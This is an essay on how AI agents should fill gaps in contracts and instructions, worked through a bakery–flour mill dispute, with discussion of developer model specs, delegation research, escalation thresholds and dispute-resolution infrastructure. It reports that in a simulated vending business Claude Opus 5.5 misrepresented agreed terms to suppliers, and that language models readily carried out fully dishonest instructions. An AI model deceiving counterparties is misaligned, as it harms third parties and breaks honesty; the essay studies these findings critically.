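People manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom fill in much of what the contracts leave out. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 doesn't mention hurricanes or rotten peas, but both sides would expect either to matter. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build AI that can likewise use law and custom to fill the gaps in its instructions.

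This is a sensible default, but outside norms sometimes conflict. A grain arbitrator would hold the mill to its delivery date, while a purchasing manager in a good year would accept a late delivery. Firms also have different habits. A new employee learns the bakery's habits within a few weeks, but a model may assume those of an average bakery unless someone tells it otherwise.

After the export ban, the bakery's agent faces two gaps. The contract doesn't mention bans, and the agent's instructions don't mention suppliers in trouble. The agent has to ask what the mill and the bakery would have agreed to in order to fill the first gap, and what the bakery wants now to fill the second. For instance, the contract may clearly entitle the bakery to flour at $1.00, while the owner would rather help a mill she has bought from for twenty years.

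An agent that treats these questions as one may give away a right because a compromise looks fair, or enforce one only because the contract allows it. It would do better to work out what the contract requires first, because the bakery can't reduce its duties by giving its agent new orders, and then ask what the bakery wants to do with its rights. Written guiding principles, like those the Vancouver Island doctors signed, could narrow the gaps in both the contract and the agent's instructions if each firm also gave them to its agent as instructions.

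### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

The companies that train the models fill some of the gaps in the instructions. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In March 2026, *Our approach to the Model Spec* explained that the Spec covers agents that must fill in details on their own while controlling side effects. That October, OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address".

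*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that a model that follows instructions "only literally" fails people in cases they didn't anticipate, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its judgment for theirs. In OpenAI's view, the model should point out what the person may have overlooked but not treat its prediction of what they will decide as their decision.

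Suppose the bakery has told its agent to hold the mill to the contract, and the mill then offers $0.40 per kg to cancel flour on which the bakery makes $0.30. Under this guidance, the agent should report the offer to the bakery before acting on it. This case is easy, though, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples also have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

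OpenAI gives less detail about people on the other side of a deal. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes the value of care as including attention to the circumstances of those affected and respect for relevant social and professional norms. An agent could read that as a reason to follow the customs of the flour trade. Honesty means being truthful about what the model knows and does, which would rule out an invented cost of $1.50.

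The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 says that in a negotiation, Claude should be "honest and considerate toward the other party" without representing that party's interests. It also says Claude shouldn't deceive third parties on a principal's behalf and should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". During long tasks, Claude should avoid stopping needlessly, for example by asking a question and continuing with other work, but should be more willing to pause before an action that could do serious damage.

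Neither OpenAI's five values nor Anthropic's guidance on negotiation specifically covers agreements already in force. An agent could satisfy both companies by either refusing or granting the mill's request, as long as it did so honestly. Even openly announcing that it won't pay the last bill would deceive nobody, so an agent would have to base any objection on broader ideas about harm and professional conduct.

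AI models also don't always follow their developers' published rules. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports OpenAI's acknowledgment that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In Andon Labs' simulated vending business, Claude Opus 5.5 misrepresented agreed terms to suppliers, although Anthropic's rules forbid that kind of deception.

### What people ask for when they only set a goal

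If the developer leaves the question open, the principal's own instructions matter more, and the form of those instructions seems to affect how honest people are. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes an experiment in which people rolled a die and earned more money for reporting higher numbers, so they could earn more by lying. Some participants reported the number themselves, and others had a machine do it. Among those who used a machine, one group wrote a rule for what it should report after each roll, while another only set a dial somewhere between accuracy and profit.

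About 95% of people were honest when they reported the roll themselves, compared with about 75% of those who wrote rules. People who set the dial could profit from a lie without spelling it out, and only 12% to 16% of them chose full honesty.

The researchers also had people write instructions in ordinary language for human agents and for language models. The models were far more likely than the humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Specific prohibitions reduced this but usually didn't eliminate it. These models were older than those in the catering simulation, where a short warning also greatly reduced breaches.

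A bakery owner who would never tell a clerk to invent a shortfall in a delivery might therefore tell an agent to cut flour costs by 5% and not ask how. The comparison is imperfect because a die roll involves no supplier and the participants had no reputation to lose. People who turned a dial away from accuracy also knew what they were giving up, whereas an owner who types "maximize profit" may not have thought about honesty. But in either case, the owner leaves the agent a choice that the owner hasn't openly made. People who wrote rules were more honest, which suggests asking the owner specific questions during setup, such as what the agent should do if a truck is late or a supplier says it can't afford to deliver.

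### Letting the agent decide within limits

Even good instructions won't settle every request, so someone has to decide the rest. The table shows four requests the mill might make with six months (50,000 kg) left on the contract.

| The mill's request | What is at stake for the bakery | Who could decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept a truck two hours late | Very little | The agent |
| Pay $1.20 for one month | $1,600 | A manager |
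| Cancel the remaining flour for $0.40 per kg | A gain of $5,000 or a loss of $10,000 | A manager |
| Pay $1.20 for six months to keep the mill out of bankruptcy | A gain of $5,000 or a loss of $10,000 | A manager, after a neutral has checked the mill's books |

An agent can deal with a late truck in seconds, at any hour. The bakery could let its agent make small allowances worth up to $400 a month in total, as long as the agent records each one and tells the mill that the bakery keeps its rights. The limit has to apply to the total because, if it applied to each request, the mill's agent could ask for $390 every week and collect about $20,000 a year, two-thirds of what the bakery expects to gain from the contract.

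The bakery also has to decide how much to tell the mill about these limits. A mill that knows about the $400 will find a reason to ask for it every month, but one that knows nothing may reasonably believe the agent can agree to much more than it can. The bakery can mostly protect itself by disclosing the kinds of change the agent can't make and keeping the budget private. For example, the contract might state that only a named manager can change the price, the quantity or the end date.

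Such a restriction also makes the agent harder to wear down. If the agent can't raise the price, the mill gains nothing by rephrasing its request. The mill will then turn to the manager, so the bakery stays firm only if the manager does.

### Asking the principal

An agent should refer a request to a person when the likely cost of its own mistake is greater than the cost of asking. Let p be the chance that the agent would choose differently from the manager, L the loss if it does, and c the cost of the manager's time and the delay. The agent should ask when

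p × L > c.

If the agent gets it wrong 10% of the time and asking costs $40, it should ask whenever more than $400 is at stake. A month at $1.20 puts $1,600 at stake, so the agent should ask, because the expected loss from deciding alone is $160.

A manager can help decide whether to accept the offer to cancel, because the agent may have only the invoices to go on. If the flour is worth $1.30 per kg to the bakery, accepting $0.40 per kg leaves it $5,000 better off over six months. But if the bakery needs this flour for the loaf it is known for, which the manager would know, the flour may be worth $1.60 per kg and accepting would leave the bakery $10,000 worse off.

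An agent can also ask for permission too often. Desai and Riedl note that OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites for people, was supposed to ask permission before any significant or irreversible action, and that constant confirmation may frustrate users who want the agent to work alone. They suggest separate research on when an agent should clarify its authority at the start and when it should seek approval just before acting. For the bakery, clarifying early usually takes less time, since one conversation about suppliers in trouble could settle dozens of later requests.

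A counterparty can also exploit the rule by sending many requests. The mill's agent spends almost nothing on each request, but the bakery spends $40, so five a week would cost the bakery more than $10,000 a year. The manager might also get tired and start approving requests without reading them. The bakery's agent could prevent this by refusing every request, but that would also block the cancellation that benefits both firms.

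A fee for each request that reaches a person would separate genuine requests from opportunistic ones fairly well. Suppose the mill doesn't need help but thinks it has a 5% chance of getting $1.20 per kg for a month. The request is worth $80 to it on average, so a $100 fee would discourage it. But suppose flour really costs $1.50 per kg to make, and the mill would save $800 by paying the bakery $0.40 per kg to cancel a month's deliveries. If it expects the bakery to accept four out of five such offers, the request is worth $640 on average, and the mill will pay the fee. Small requests that the agent can settle alone should stay free, or the mill may stop asking to swap a Tuesday delivery for a Wednesday one.

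### Bringing in a neutral

A manager can't see the mill's accounts any better than an agent can. This matters most in the last row of the table, where the mill says it will go bankrupt unless the bakery pays $1.20. Suppose the bakery couldn't find flour elsewhere or collect damages from a bankrupt mill. Agreeing would then preserve a $5,000 gain for the bakery if the mill is telling the truth, but cost it $10,000 if the mill is bluffing. The bakery should therefore agree only if it is more than two-thirds sure the mill is telling the truth.

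A neutral accountant could read the mill's books and tell the bakery only whether the mill is close to bankruptcy. If the bakery initially thinks the mill's claim is as likely to be true as false, that answer is worth $2,500 to it on average, because it can then help an honest mill and refuse a bluffing one. The bakery still decides what to do, whereas some hardship rules let a judge set a new price. But a check that takes two weeks and costs $1,000 is too slow and expensive for a problem like a late truck.

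In 2026 the American Arbitration Association, which administers private dispute resolution, proposed building more of the systems that such a neutral would need. The association's *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce* summarizes a paper by its president, Bridget McCormack, and David Fischer, who runs the company Integra Ledger. McCormack and Fischer say that systems for agents should be able to establish who is behind an action, whom the agent is acting for, what the parties agreed, and what authority the agent had. A record of the agent's authority would help with the bakery's problem of limits that the mill doesn't know about.

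McCormack and David Hoffman, the law professor who tested how well models fill gaps, don't expect ordinary market development to supply this infrastructure, according to AAA-ICDR's summary of their paper, McCormack's second. Unless the companies building agent commerce create it deliberately, courts and regulators will settle the disputes with doctrines not designed for autonomous agents, and the results will probably be expensive and inconsistent.

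The Association has an interest here, since its customers are firms that want to avoid the courts. Other scholars, including Gervais and Nay, think existing contract law is adequate. Courts also usually publish their reasons, whereas arbitration is usually private, so one court ruling about an agent's authority to change a price could guide thousands of other firms. But a lawsuit is far too slow and expensive for most disputes over flour.

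The companion Legal Context Protocol is a proposed technical standard whose promoters go further. They counted more than twenty protocols for agent commerce in March 2026 and write that none of them deals with what happens when a transaction goes wrong. These protocols are shared technical rules that let agents find services, negotiate prices and pay. The promoters compare seven of them in a table, including systems from Visa and Mastercard, and only their own standard gets a "yes" for dispute resolution, though they chose the rows and assigned the marks themselves.

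The claim is exaggerated for card payments, because protection can exist outside the protocol. Riedl and Desai point out that a bank can often reverse a purchase if an agent buys the wrong item or a seller doesn't deliver. The claim is more convincing for digital currency payments, which can be hard to reverse, and for long supply contracts. If the mill can deliver only half a load next week, the bakery will have less bread to sell even if it gets a refund.

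Under the proposed standard, every company would put its legal terms in the same place on its website, and agents would create a lasting record of which version they accepted. The contract could then specify a neutral third party and a way to reach them. The standard would help two agents prove that the price was $1.00, or that a manager had approved $1.20 for March, but it wouldn't settle whether the manager should approve $1.20 for April. And if bringing a dispute became as easy as sending a message, the mill's agent could dispute every refusal, so the firms would probably want the loser to pay the third party's fee.
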